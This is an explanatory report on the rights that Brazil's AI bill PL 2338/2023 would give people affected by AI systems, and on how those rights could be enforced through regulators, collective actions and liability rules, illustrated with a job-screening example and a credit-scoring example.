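# The rights of people affected by AI under Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023, and how they could be enforced

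## What is PL 2338/2023, and whom would it protect?

PL 2338/2023 is a bill in Brazil's National Congress that would set general national rules for artificial intelligence. "PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, a draft statute. The bill would place duties on the companies and public bodies that build, supply or use AI systems. It would also give a basic set of rights to people affected by any AI system, and a stronger set to people affected by systems that carry serious risk. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. According to the latest reports, it is still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, so nobody can yet invoke these rights.

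### From a commission of jurists to the Chamber

In 2022 the president of the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a single text to replace several pending AI bills, the oldest from 2019. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the resulting draft as PL 2338 in 2023. On 15 August of that year, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bills connected with the jurists' work, according to a June 2024 report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.

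As rapporteur, Gomes could propose a substitute, which replaces the full text of a bill as introduced. He presented substitutes on 7 and 18 June 2024 and revised versions on 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. The committee approved the last version the day he filed it. The Senate's official timeline, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that the full Senate adopted it on 10 December, with one wording change to Article 44, on a public database of high-risk systems. Four senators (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) voted against it. Seven other AI bills were archived as a result. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

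The description of the bill below follows the draft of 3 December 2024, which Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, presented to the committee two days before its vote. According to the Senate's timeline, he accepted only one more amendment between that draft and the version of 5 December. This was Amendment 157, which leaves to separate legislation any regulation of online content that could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend posts. The draft and the text that the Senate passed are therefore probably very close on the points covered here, though wording and article numbers may differ.

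In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had hoped for a committee vote by 9 June 2026 and a floor vote by the end of that month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote because Ribeiro's report was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, also reported that he wanted to consult the Senate. Such talks are practical because, under Article 65 of the Constitution, any amendment by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, where it started.

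Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August and was continuing to work on strategic bills during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. News outlets do not appear to have reported a vote between then and early December. On 2 December 2026, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess. He named the budget as a priority and promised votes on pending matters, but the announcement, Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*, does not mention AI.

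### The affected person or group

Article 4 of the 3 December draft defines an affected person or group as a natural person, or a group of people, "directly or indirectly" impacted by an AI system. The definition excludes companies but is otherwise broad. A person need not have used the system, have a contract with whoever runs it, or prove harm. For example, a job applicant screened out by an employer's software would qualify, even though the employer bought and operates it.

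This definition is also broader than the central one in the LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018. The LGPD protects the person to whom personal data relate. Under the AI bill, a commuter endangered by a faulty traffic-control system could count as affected even if the system had never held any data about them. The word "group" matters because an AI system can disadvantage a neighbourhood or an ethnic minority in a way that no single member could easily show, and the draft gives the group itself rights.

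The draft defines vulnerability as an imbalance of information or power made worse by conditions such as age, ethnicity, poverty or cognitive ability. It gives children, older people and people with disabilities as examples of vulnerable groups. Regulators could later add a use of AI to the high-risk list on several grounds, including its effect on a vulnerable group.

### The three kinds of AI agent

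On the other side of the relationship stand the "AI agents". The phrase invites confusion, because in this bill it has nothing to do with autonomous software. It covers people and organisations, public or private, in three roles:

- A developer creates an AI system, or commissions one, in order to put it on the market or use it in its own service under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges for it.
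- A distributor makes a system available for someone else to deploy.
- A deployer (*aplicador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. Configuring or maintaining the system, or feeding it data for its operation, also falls under this heading.

Suppose a software firm (the developer) writes a program that helps to diagnose patients, a reseller (the distributor) supplies it and a public hospital (the deployer) uses it. A patient will usually know only the hospital. The draft therefore requires the developers, distributors and deployers of a high-risk system to share information and give each other technical help, subject to trade secrets. Similarly, developers of general-purpose and generative models must cooperate with businesses that build on those models, for instance through an API (a programming interface), so that those businesses can respect the rights in the bill.

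A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or gives it a new purpose, is from then on treated as its developer. Three amendments would have removed the rule about new purposes, but Gomes rejected them, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. This seems right for the people affected. A program that sorts customer complaints poses little risk until someone uses it to sort applications for welfare benefits, and the original developer may not know about the new use.

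### What the bill leaves out

Article 1 limits the law's scope with four exclusions. Under one exclusion, the law would not apply to a system that a natural person uses for exclusively private and non-economic ends, such as a chatbot used to plan a holiday. Because this exclusion covers the private use, it would not obviously release the company that offers the chatbot from its own duties.

The bill also excludes systems that are both developed and used solely for national defence. A surveillance tool that the army shares with the police would not qualify. The bill has no separate exclusion for public security, and its high-risk list includes several police uses.

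The bill exempts research, testing and development until a system goes on the market or into service. Other laws still apply during that time, including the LGPD and the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 (CDC). Developers who test a system in real-world conditions must also follow the bill's rules, so people who encounter a prototype in the street or at a clinic are protected. The final exclusion covers services that only provide the infrastructure to store and carry data for AI systems.

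Apart from these exclusions, the regulators could create simplified regimes with lighter duties for open standards and formats (unless they are high-risk), innovation and research, and projects in the public interest. Agents under these regimes would still be subject to the law, but how much an affected person could demand of them would depend partly on regulations that do not exist yet.

### The risk tiers

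The draft sorts AI systems by what people use them for. At the top are uses of "excessive risk", which Article 13 would ban outright. They include:

- systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end;
- systems that judge a person's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk of crime or reoffending;
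- systems meant to make or spread child sexual abuse material;
- universal scoring of citizens by public authorities, where it controls access to services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way;
- autonomous weapons;
- remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in places open to the public.

The ban on live biometric identification has wide exceptions. Police could use the technology in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior authorisation, to look for victims and missing people or respond to a grave and imminent threat to life, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. The ban on autonomous weapons is also limited, because the bill exempts weapons built and used solely for national defence.

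High risk comes next. A person affected by a high-risk system would have the stronger rights: to an explanation, to contest the outcome and to human review. Article 14 lists twelve fields of use:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity;
- student admissions, assessments that decide academic progress, and the monitoring of students for anything other than security;
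- recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers;
- access to essential public and private services, including eligibility for social assistance and social security;
- the ranking of emergency calls and of priorities in services such as firefighting and medical care;
- help for judicial authorities in establishing facts and applying the law;
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
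- support for medical diagnosis and procedures;
- police analysis of large data sets to find behavioural patterns and profiles;
- investigations in which administrative authorities use AI to weigh evidence or predict offences from personal profiles;
- biometric systems that recognise emotions;
- immigration and border control.

Many of these entries carry conditions. Medical software and autonomous vehicles count only where they pose a relevant risk to people's physical safety (or, for medicine, mental safety), and admissions systems count only where they are a determining factor in the decision. The employment entry has no such condition. The list does not name credit scoring, so a loan applicant would depend on regulators treating credit as an essential private service. It also omits social networks' recommendation systems, because Gomes removed internet applications from the list in this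 draft.

Under a general exception, a system on this list is not high-risk if it is an intermediary technology that neither influences nor determines the result, or if it performs only a narrow procedural task. How much the exception covers may depend heavily on how "influences" is interpreted. For example, an employer could describe a program that ranks 500 CVs as only an aid to the recruiter who picks from the top 20, even though the ranking affects who gets an interview.

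The bill also leaves an overlap between its prohibited and high-risk tiers unresolved. Article 13 bans assessing personal traits to predict crime, while Article 14 classifies administrative authorities' use of personal profiles to predict offences as high-risk, and so permits it under conditions. Which article applies determines whether such a system is banned or is allowed to operate, in which case a person it flags may contest its output.

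People affected by systems outside these two tiers have only the basic rights, which apply whatever the risk. The draft also uses the label "systemic risk" for general-purpose and generative models with a significant potential impact on fundamental rights. This label brings extra duties for the models' developers, but it does not give affected people the stronger rights.

### The regulators, and who decides what is high-risk

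A network of regulators called the National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA) would administer the law. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would coordinate the network as the "competent authority", a supervisory role that Brasil de Fato (2024) also described in its report on the Senate's vote. The SIA would also include the sectoral authorities (the federal regulators of particular fields, such as banking or health), a council for cooperation between regulators, and a committee of experts and scientists. The ANPD would not rank above the sectoral authorities. Each sectoral authority would make and enforce the specific rules for AI in its own field, while the ANPD would issue general rules and regulate AI in any economic activity that has no regulator of its own.

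Classification starts with a preliminary risk assessment, which AI agents may carry out before releasing or using a system. Only developers of general-purpose and generative systems must do one. For other agents, the draft treats the assessment as good practice, which can count in their favour if a regulator later considers a penalty. The ANPD, working with the sectoral authorities, could reclassify a system after giving the agent notice and a chance to respond.

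The sectoral authorities would hold most of the power over the high-risk list. They would specify which applications within the twelve fields are and are not high-risk, and their view would prevail on technical matters. The ANPD would publish the consolidated list. The SIA could also add new uses that met at least one of eleven criteria, including discriminatory bias, harm that is hard to reverse, a serious effect on a vulnerable group, and opacity that makes a system hard to supervise. Gomes defended this open list against senators who wanted tighter limits, arguing that a fixed list would quickly become outdated and give an unfair advantage to businesses whose risky uses were not on it. He did agree to require regulators to study the impact of any addition, allow public participation, provide a transition period and hear the industries concerned.

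A developer or deployer that believes a system is not high-risk can also file a reasoned petition with the sectoral authority, along with its preliminary assessment. The articles on classification provide no equivalent petition for affected people who believe a system is high-risk, even though they can demand an explanation or a human review only if it is classified that way.

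## What could an affected person demand?

Under the text the Senate passed, anyone affected by an AI system would have basic rights to information about their interactions with it, protection of their personal data, and freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Articles 5 to 10 contain these rights and stronger ones for high-risk systems, along with conditions that could considerably weaken some of the rights.

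The wording discussed here comes from the revised text of 19 December 2024 (National Congress, 2024). Its Articles 5 to 10 match the 3 December draft in substance. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, likewise found that the rights chapter did not change in the final stage of the committee's work. Both belong to Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation that contributed to the jurists' draft and supported the bill.

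Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job at a company that uses a vendor's software to screen CVs. The software scores each CV from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects anyone below 60. She scores 52 and gets a rejection email within the hour. In the bill's terms, the company is the deployer and the vendor is the developer. The tool is high-risk because Article 14 lists the screening of job candidates.

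### Information and data protection

Article 5 sets out the basic rights. The first is a right to information about one's interactions with AI systems, including the fact that an interaction is automated. The information must be free, accessible and easy to understand, and must use standard, easily recognised icons or symbols. AI agents may add other formats. The company could meet at least part of this duty with a symbol and a short notice beside the button for uploading a CV.

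The word "interactions" in Article 5 could be disputed. Someone who talks to a chatbot clearly interacts with it, but the applicant only filled in a form, and the software processed her CV later, out of her sight. The company might argue that she never interacted with the software. That argument is hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of an affected person, which includes people whom a system affects only indirectly, but Article 5 does not settle the point. It also does not specify when the company must provide the information, so it is unclear whether the company would have to tell her before she applies.

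The notice might also tell her very little. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of more than 50 civil society organisations, proposes a separate right to information about a system's capabilities and limitations. Without that right, the company might be able to comply by disclosing only that software screens applications, even if it knew that the software often misread certain CV formats.

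The right to information has one exception, for systems dedicated "solely and exclusively" to cybersecurity and cyberdefence, under terms that regulators would set. A program that only detects intrusions on a company's network could qualify, but a recruitment tool that also scans attachments for viruses could not. The other rights in Article 5 would still apply, so even exempt systems would have to respect data protection and avoid unlawful discrimination.

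The right to privacy and data protection mostly refers to existing laws, above all the LGPD, and adds little that the applicant could not already claim. It does confirm that a company complying with the AI law must still comply with data protection law. The LGPD already lets people object to some uses of their data, but Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) argues that this right works poorly in practice, citing X, LinkedIn and Meta as companies that began using their users' data to train AI by default. It calls for Article 5 to include an express right to object to such training. Under the current text, the applicant would have to rely on the LGPD to stop the vendor from training its next model on her CV.

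Article 5 also requires systems intended for vulnerable groups to be transparent, to use simple language suited to the users' age and cognitive ability, and to serve the group's best interests. This would help, for example, people with intellectual disabilities who use a job-matching service designed for them, but probably not those who apply through a company's ordinary website, because its software is not intended for a vulnerable group. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would extend the rule to all systems that affect such groups. Data Privacy Brasil notes that the bill defines "vulnerability" but not "vulnerable group", the term it uses more often.

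### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 5 gives people a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination, and a right to have discriminatory bias corrected, whether direct or indirect. The definitions are in Article 4.

Discrimination in general means any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in any area of public or private life, that meets three conditions:

- its purpose or effect is to cancel or restrict someone's equal recognition, enjoyment or exercise of a legal right or freedom;
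- it does so in an abusive or unlawful way;
- it is based on personal characteristics.

The applicant would not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate, because a discriminatory effect is enough. If the software deducted points from every CV with a woman's name, this would count even if the model had picked up the pattern from past hiring decisions without the vendor intending it. The definition also has no closed list of characteristics, so it could cover traits such as accent or place of origin as well as sex and race.

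Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion puts a person or group at a disadvantage, or could do so. Suppose the software deducts points for any gap in employment longer than a year. The rule doesn't refer to sex, but it may disadvantage women more if more women than men stop work to care for children. If the applicant lost 15 points because of such a gap, that deduction alone put her below the threshold.

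To count as indirect discrimination, a neutral criterion must also be "abusive or unlawful" in itself, and Article 4 does not define "abusive". The company could argue that recent experience matters in accounting because tax rules change often. She could reply that a short course would solve that problem, or that the software penalises a gap of 13 months as heavily as one of ten years. The bill gives no test for choosing between these arguments. Statistics showing that the tool rejects more women than men would therefore be useful evidence, but probably not enough by themselves.

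"Correction" is also ambiguous. Article 5 does not specify whether the company must only fix the software for future applicants or must reconsider the people the biased version rejected. The second reading fits better with a right that belongs to the affected person, since fixing the software only for later applicants would not help her.

For high-risk systems, Article 18 adds more specific duties. The company, as deployer, would have to use tools or processes to check its results for discriminatory outcomes, and adopt mitigation measures. It would also have to prevent and reduce bias where the risk arises from how it applies the system. The vendor would have a similar duty to prevent and reduce bias. These duties call for "reasonable efforts", so a biased result would not automatically prove that either had breached Article 18, though it could still breach the applicant's right under Article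 5.

### The right to an explanation

The first of the high-risk rights in Article 6 is the right to an explanation of the system's decision, recommendation or prediction. Because this right covers more than final decisions, the applicant could ask about her score of 52 as well as the resulting rejection.

The explanation must contain "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information. Under Article 7, the procedure must be free and the language simple enough to help the person understand the result. A reply that "our system found other candidates more suitable" would almost certainly fail this standard, because it would not help her understand her own result. A better answer would be that the software deducted 15 points for an employment gap and 10 because it found no accounting certificate. She could then check whether the software had missed the certificate on page two.

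Nothing in Article 7 requires a person to write the explanation. The company could generate it automatically, provided that it met the same standard.

The company could withhold some information as trade secrets. Article 6 requires explanations to respect commercial and industrial secrecy, which would probably protect the vendor's source code, the details of its model and perhaps the exact formula for weighing each factor. Secrecy should not justify refusing to give any explanation, since the same sentence requires sufficient information. Other cases would be harder to settle, for example if the vendor argued that disclosing the 15-point penalty would let competitors copy its method or let candidates game the score. Article 6 leaves the content of explanations to regulation and does not state who decides whether a disputed claim of secrecy is justified.

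The bill also requires agents to implement all the Article 6 rights "considering the state of the art of technological development". Article 4 defines this as reasonable and available technical means, based on scientific and technological evidence and established good practice. The test therefore depends on what is reasonably available in general. If other screening tools can show which factors lowered a score, the company could not easily excuse itself by saying that the tool it bought lacks this function.

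The clause could also protect opaque systems. If no reasonable method exists for explaining a kind of model, its deployer might offer only a general description of how it works. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to delete the clause for this reason. It argues that a system should not be in use if its developers and users cannot provide even a minimal explanation. This argument is persuasive for recruitment, where an employer can choose a simpler tool or have a person read the CVs. It is less persuasive for a medical system that detects a disease more accurately than any explainable alternative, because banning that system could harm patients.

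The clause does not fully excuse the agent, who must still "always" take effective and proportionate measures. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have added further limits to the Article 6 rights, including technical feasibility and usefulness, because he considered the existing conditions balanced. His rejection is therefore weak evidence of how strictly a regulator would apply those conditions.

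Timing may matter more to the applicant than any of this. Article 7 requires an explanation within a "reasonable" time, which depends on the complexity of the system and the number of agents involved, but it sets no number of days. A company that needs information from its vendor could therefore ask for more time, although Article 18 requires the two to cooperate. The competent authority would later set deadlines and procedures, including a simplified procedure, taking into account the size of the agent, especially if it is a small business or a startup. While the applicant waits, the company may hire someone else, because nothing in Articles 5 to 10 pauses the decision or keeps the vacancy open.

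### Contestation and human review

Once the applicant knows why the software rejected her, she could contest the result and request a review. Article 6 does not restrict the grounds, so she could point out a factual error (the missed certificate), argue that the employment-gap rule is discriminatory, or object that the software ignored relevant experience. Like the right to an explanation, this right covers decisions, recommendations and predictions.

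A separate item in Article 6 gives her the right to human review of decisions. The two rights overlap, but they differ in two ways. First, human review requires a person to look at the case. The right to request a review does not specify who must carry it out, so the company might respond by correcting her data and running the software again. Second, the item on human review mentions only "decisions" and leaves out recommendations and predictions.

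That omission could be important. In the example, the software rejects the applicant, so there is clearly an automated decision to review. Suppose instead that the software gives her 52 points and a recruiter, who has 300 other applications to read, rejects her after glancing at the score. The company could argue that a human has already made the decision and that the software only made a recommendation. She would still be entitled to an explanation of the score and could contest it, but her claim to a new human review would be weaker. Articles 5 to 10 do not say that a decision counts as automated whenever the person in charge merely accepts the system's output, but a regulator could close this gap by adopting that rule.

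The bill does not set an order for using these rights, so she could demand human review on the day of the rejection. Asking for the explanation first would usually make sense, because a reviewer is more likely to change the result if the applicant can point to a specific mistake. But if the vacancy is about to close, she would do better to make all three requests together.

Human review must take into account "the context, the risk and the state of the art". This could justify a quick check for a minor decision and a more thorough one where someone's livelihood is at stake. An agent, such as an employer, could also argue that it may refuse review where it considers the risk low, even though the system is high-risk. The wording makes this argument difficult, because a factor that shapes how a right works does not normally remove the right.

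Article 6 also does not require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision, to have the power to reverse it, or to give reasons for upholding it. Senator Humberto Costa, in an unsuccessful amendment on hiring and promotion, argued that human review lets a company find and correct bias and explain opaque decisions to candidates. Review can do this only if the reviewer reads the file. A recruiter who confirms the score of 52 in ten seconds has arguably carried out a human review, but the applicant has gained nothing from it.

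Article 7's rules on cost and time cover only explanations. In his 3 December draft, Gomes changed "information" to "explanation" in the paragraph on deadlines to match the rest of that article. Contestation and human review therefore have no deadline of their own, not even a "reasonable" one, and no express guarantee that they are free. Article 10 could help fill this gap. It requires the competent authority, in cooperation with the sectoral authorities, to issue general guidelines on how people exercise their rights against each AI agent. These guidelines could also settle whether the applicant should go to the company, the vendor or both. Until then, it would make sense for her to start with the company, which knows who she is. Article 9 requires agents of high-risk systems to explain clearly how people can use their rights, so she should at least be able to find out where to write.

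### Does the exemption in Article 8 reach human review?

Under Article 8, human supervision of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to people's rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The people in charge of supervision must be able to understand and interpret the system, make decisions and intervene. The bill drops the supervision requirement where it is "demonstrably impossible" to meet or would take disproportionate effort, but the agent must then adopt effective alternative measures.

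This exemption probably leaves the applicant's right to human review intact, though an employer might cite it to refuse a review. Article 8 exempts agents from *supervisão* (supervision), while Article 6 grants a right to *revisão* (review). Supervision is a continuing duty to monitor a system as it operates, whereas review happens after a decision, when the affected person asks for it. Article 6 also sets its own qualifiers on human review, which would be largely unnecessary if the Article 8 exemption already covered it.

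Review can also be easy when supervision is impossible. A bank's anti-fraud system may block payments in milliseconds, too fast for any employee to intervene, but an employee can review a blocked payment the next morning. Human review could even be one of the "effective alternative measures" that Article 8 requires.

An agent could argue that whatever makes supervision impossible also makes meaningful review impossible. The provisions on supervision and review are in the same section of the bill, and a reviewer who cannot understand or interpret a system may be able to do little more than repeat its answer. This might be plausible for a very complex system, but it would be a weak argument in recruitment, because a person can read a CV without understanding the software that scored it. Even if a company with 50,000 applicants could show that supervising every score would take disproportionate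 effort, it would need to review only the cases of those who asked.

The exemption could still hurt the applicant indirectly, because less supervision means fewer chances to notice the software's mistakes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would replace the exemption with a ban on marketing any system that people cannot supervise without disproportionate effort. The word "demonstrably" in the current text suggests that the company would at least have to prove that supervision is impossible.

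### If the employer is a public body

The applicant would have a stronger claim if the job were at a public body, such as a public hospital. Article 23 requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to give citizens an "effective" right to human explanation and human review. The right applies to decisions that have relevant legal effects (roughly, negative legal consequences for a person's fundamental rights) or that significantly affect the person's interests. The competent public official must provide both the explanation and the review, so an automatically generated explanation would not be enough. The paragraph that grants this right does not mention the state of the art. The same rule covers private companies that run public services.

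### If the tool is not high-risk

The applicant's position would be much weaker if the software fell outside the high-risk category. She would keep the Article 5 rights, and Article 17 would still require the company to respect them. But under the bill she could not demand an explanation of her score, contest it or insist on human review. She might still have a right to a review under the LGPD, which has its own conditions. The company would not have the Article 8 duty of supervision or the Article 9 duty to publish procedures, and it would not have to carry out the specific checks for bias in Article 18.

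The company in the original example would struggle to avoid the high-risk label. Its software rejects everyone who scores below 60, which determines the result, so it could not qualify for the exception for intermediary tools. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format probably could. Software that summarises each CV for a recruiter is a harder case, because a summary that leaves out the applicant's accounting certificate could lose her the job even if it contains no score or recommendation.

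She would find it hard to prove this. To show that the software influenced the decision, she would need to know what it produced and how the recruiter used it, but she would be entitled to an explanation only if the software were already high-risk. Without an explanation, she would also struggle to enforce her right not to face discrimination, because she may never learn that an employment gap lowered her score by 15 points. Coalizão Direitos na Rede proposes to let people use the Article 6 rights against any system, whatever its classification, if they can show danger or actual harm. This would help someone who could already show an injury, such as a patient who received the wrong treatment. It would do less for a rejected candidate who suspects that the software treated her unfairly but has only a two-line email as evidence.

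## How could a person or a group enforce these rights?

Article 11 of the 3 December 2024 draft would let people defend their rights before "the competent administrative body" or in court, individually or collectively, under the laws that already govern such cases. An attempt to limit claims to the administrative route failed in the Senate, and the draft does not require people to complain to a regulator before suing. Consumer bodies already provide another route.

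Suppose a bank uses one model to decide on personal loans, and the model refuses 20,000 customers in a year. It deducts points for certain postcodes, so it refuses people in poorer neighbourhoods far more often than others with the same income and payment record. Each refused customer sees only "credit not approved" in the bank's app.

### Is credit scoring high-risk?

Credit scoring is missing from the high-risk list, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on whether a loan is an "essential" private service, a term the draft does not define. In May 2024, Idec (2024), a national consumer association, called the omission a gap and asked the Senate committee to fill it, but the December draft did not. The customers could argue that credit is essential because people without it struggle to rent a home or survive an emergency. The bank could reply that a loan for a new television is not essential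 in the way that water or electricity is.

The Central Bank, as the likely sectoral authority for banks, would probably decide whether credit scoring counts as high-risk. It could list credit scoring under the "essential services" entry, or add it as a new high-risk use because of its potential for discriminatory bias. The draft leaves the federal executive to name the sectoral authorities, so the Central Bank's role is not certain.

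If the model were not classified as high-risk, the customers would have only the bill's basic rights. They could still complain or sue, but they might find few documents to support their case, because the bank would not have to assess the model's risk in advance. In March 2026 CGI.br, the committee that sets guidelines for Brazil's internet, criticised this as a contradiction in a law based on risk and recommended making the assessment compulsory.

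### Complaining to a regulator

The draft's only express channel for complaints is in Article 46, which would have the ANPD receive anonymous reports and protect the identity of the people who make them. But Article 48 gives each sectoral authority the power to supervise and punish in its own field. A customer could report a bank's AI model to the ANPD, while the Central Bank would have the power to penalise the bank. The draft does not require either regulator to forward complaints to the other, though it lets the ANPD sign agreements with other regulators on how to coordinate their powers.

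The ANPD would act as "residual regulator" for activities that have no regulator of their own, with full powers to make rules, inspect and punish. When some senators objected that this concentrated too much power in one body, Gomes clarified that the ANPD would step in only where no sectoral authority exists. The rejected job applicant would probably deal with the ANPD, unless the executive named a labour body as a sectoral authority.

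A sectoral authority could demand a system's preliminary risk assessment, receive its impact assessment, and order the company to reverse or reduce the effects of a serious incident. The ANPD could reclassify a system, order an impact assessment, and carry out or order an audit. Together they could investigate a high-risk system that they suspected of violating people's rights.

The joint investigations cover only high-risk systems. The ANPD could audit a lower-risk model only if the model produced "relevant legal effects" on fundamental rights or freedoms. The bank might argue that nobody has a fundamental right to a loan, but the customers could reasonably answer that they have a right to equal treatment.

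The bill does not guarantee complainants a decision on their own case. Its penalty procedure guarantees the accused company a full defence but gives the complainant no role. Under Law 9.784 of 1999, federal bodies must expressly decide on complaints within their powers, so a regulator should not ignore a customer's complaint about a refused loan. But it could comply by deciding only whether to open an inspection, without ruling on whether the bank should have approved the loan.

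A settlement might help the customers more. The ANPD and the sectoral authorities could make agreements with companies to end an irregularity or a dispute, and the Central Bank could use such an agreement to make the bank reassess the applications it refused. But the draft does not give the customers a say in the terms.

### What penalties could regulators impose?

Article 50 lists six penalties:

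- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the violation;
- a restriction or ban, for up to five years, on joining regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing new systems;
- partial or total suspension of the system, temporary or permanent;
- a ban on processing particular databases.

The bill's wording on the maximum fine is unclear. It limits a fine to R$50 million per violation "or", for private companies, up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. For a banking group with revenue of R$20 billion, 2% would be R$400 million. Regulators might read the clause as letting them choose the higher figure, but R$50 million is more likely to be the ceiling, because the clause limits the fine "in total" to that amount and a later paragraph refers to this "total limit". The LGPD also caps its 2% fine at R$50 million per violation.

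For the customers, suspension could matter more than any fine, because it would force the bank to stop using the model. If the ANPD had reason to fear harm that would be hard to repair, it could also take preventive measures before or during a case, including fines for disobeying an order. None of the six penalties would compensate the customers or oblige the bank to reconsider their applications. Article 50 preserves the duty to repair the damage in full, but a customer would normally have to reach a settlement or go to court to enforce it.

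Public bodies would face the same penalties except fines. For a banned system, the minimum penalty would be a fine and, for a company, suspension of its activities. The bans would apply 180 days after the law's publication, but Article 50, which sets these penalties, would take effect only after 730 days. For the roughly 18 months in between, regulators could not use Article 50 to fine the operator of a banned system.

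### A second bill on the regulators

The ANPD's legal status has changed since the Senate's vote. *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a December 2025 note for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (Marques Junior, 2025), describes it as a regulatory agency. The "A" in its name now stands for "Agência" instead of "Autoridade". The change does not give it the powers in the AI bill, which still depend on Congress.

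The federal executive also proposed its own version of the SIA in PL 6237/2025, introduced on 8 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*, 2025). According to CGI.br (2026), the government filed this bill to avoid a "defect of initiative". Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies, so the courts could strike down a structure that began with a senator's bill. PL 2338 faces this risk because it originated in the Senate and assigns new work to the ANPD.

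PL 6237 would place the regulators under a council of up to five ministers and the head of the ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, and the regulators would have to follow its guidelines when deciding which duties to relax or waive. This could expose enforcement to political pressure, especially where the government wanted to promote the industry it was regulating.

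In other respects the executive's version would suit the bank's customers better. Each sectoral authority would receive anonymous reports and order audits in its own field, so the customers could take both their complaint and their request for an audit to the Central Bank. Regulators could also open a case to determine how risky a system is on receiving a reasoned request. The Senate text limits such requests to companies, but PL 6237 does not, so the customers or Idec could ask the Central Bank to examine the credit model, subject to regulations setting out the procedure.

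### Going to court

Any of the 20,000 customers could sue the bank individually. Small claims courts hear civil cases worth up to 40 times the minimum wage, and claimants do not need a lawyer for claims up to 20 times the minimum wage. But these courts take only simpler cases, and one that needs an expert to examine a credit model might not qualify. A single customer would also struggle to spot the pattern, because one refusal does not show how the model treats a neighbourhood.

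A collective action suits this problem better. The draft creates no new procedure for it and relies on existing law, mainly the Public Civil Action Law of 1985 and the CDC. These laws allow the following to sue:

- public prosecutors and public defenders;
- federal, state and municipal governments, and public bodies that defend consumers;
- associations at least one year old whose purposes include protecting the interests at stake.

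The draft gives rights to affected groups, but a group of refused customers could not appoint one member to sue for everyone, as they could in an American class action. They would have to persuade one of these bodies to act or form an association themselves. If the case was urgent, the new association would need a judge to waive the one-year rule.

Prosecutors have an advantage because they can open a civil inquiry and demand documents before they sue. They could ask the bank for a year of loan decisions and compare refusal rates by postcode. If the evidence was strong, they could offer the bank a court-enforceable conduct agreement instead of going to trial. The bill would also provide evidence about high-risk systems by making the conclusions of their impact assessments public, except for trade secrets.

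The action could ask the court to order the bank to stop using postcodes, which would protect everyone who might apply for a loan. It could also seek compensation, but only for customers already refused. For that claim, the court would first rule in general terms on whether the bank was liable. Each customer would then have to prove that the model had refused them and what they had lost. If the compensation claim failed, customers who had not joined the case could still bring their own.

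### Who is liable, and who has to prove it?

Under Article 35, the CDC continues to govern harm in consumer relations. The Superior Court of Justice has long held that the CDC applies to banks, so the customers would not have to prove that the bank was at fault. They would need to show that a defect in its service caused them a loss.

For cases outside consumer relations, Article 36 refers to the Civil Code and special laws. The Civil Code usually requires fault, but imposes strict liability where the law provides for it or where an activity by its nature creates risk for others. To choose between these regimes, a judge would have to consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk and the kind of agents involved. A high-risk label could help a victim argue for strict liability, but would not guarantee it. Idec had asked for strict and joint liability for every AI system, so that victims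 would not have to argue for strict liability and could claim the full amount from any company in the chain.

The draft does more to help victims prove their claims. Article 37 would require the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is *hipossuficiente* (at a serious disadvantage in resources or knowledge) or when the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome. The CDC already allows a reversal if a consumer is at such a disadvantage or the claim is plausible, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion. Article 37 would also cover people who are not consumers, such as the job applicant.

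If the burden of proof were reversed, the bank might have to show that postcodes did not affect the refusals, or that it had a lawful reason to use them. This would be far easier for the bank than proving the opposite would be for a customer. Reversing the burden would help less in proving the amount of the loss, since only the customer knows what happened after the refusal. Someone who borrowed elsewhere at 6% a month instead of 3% would still need to produce the loan contract.

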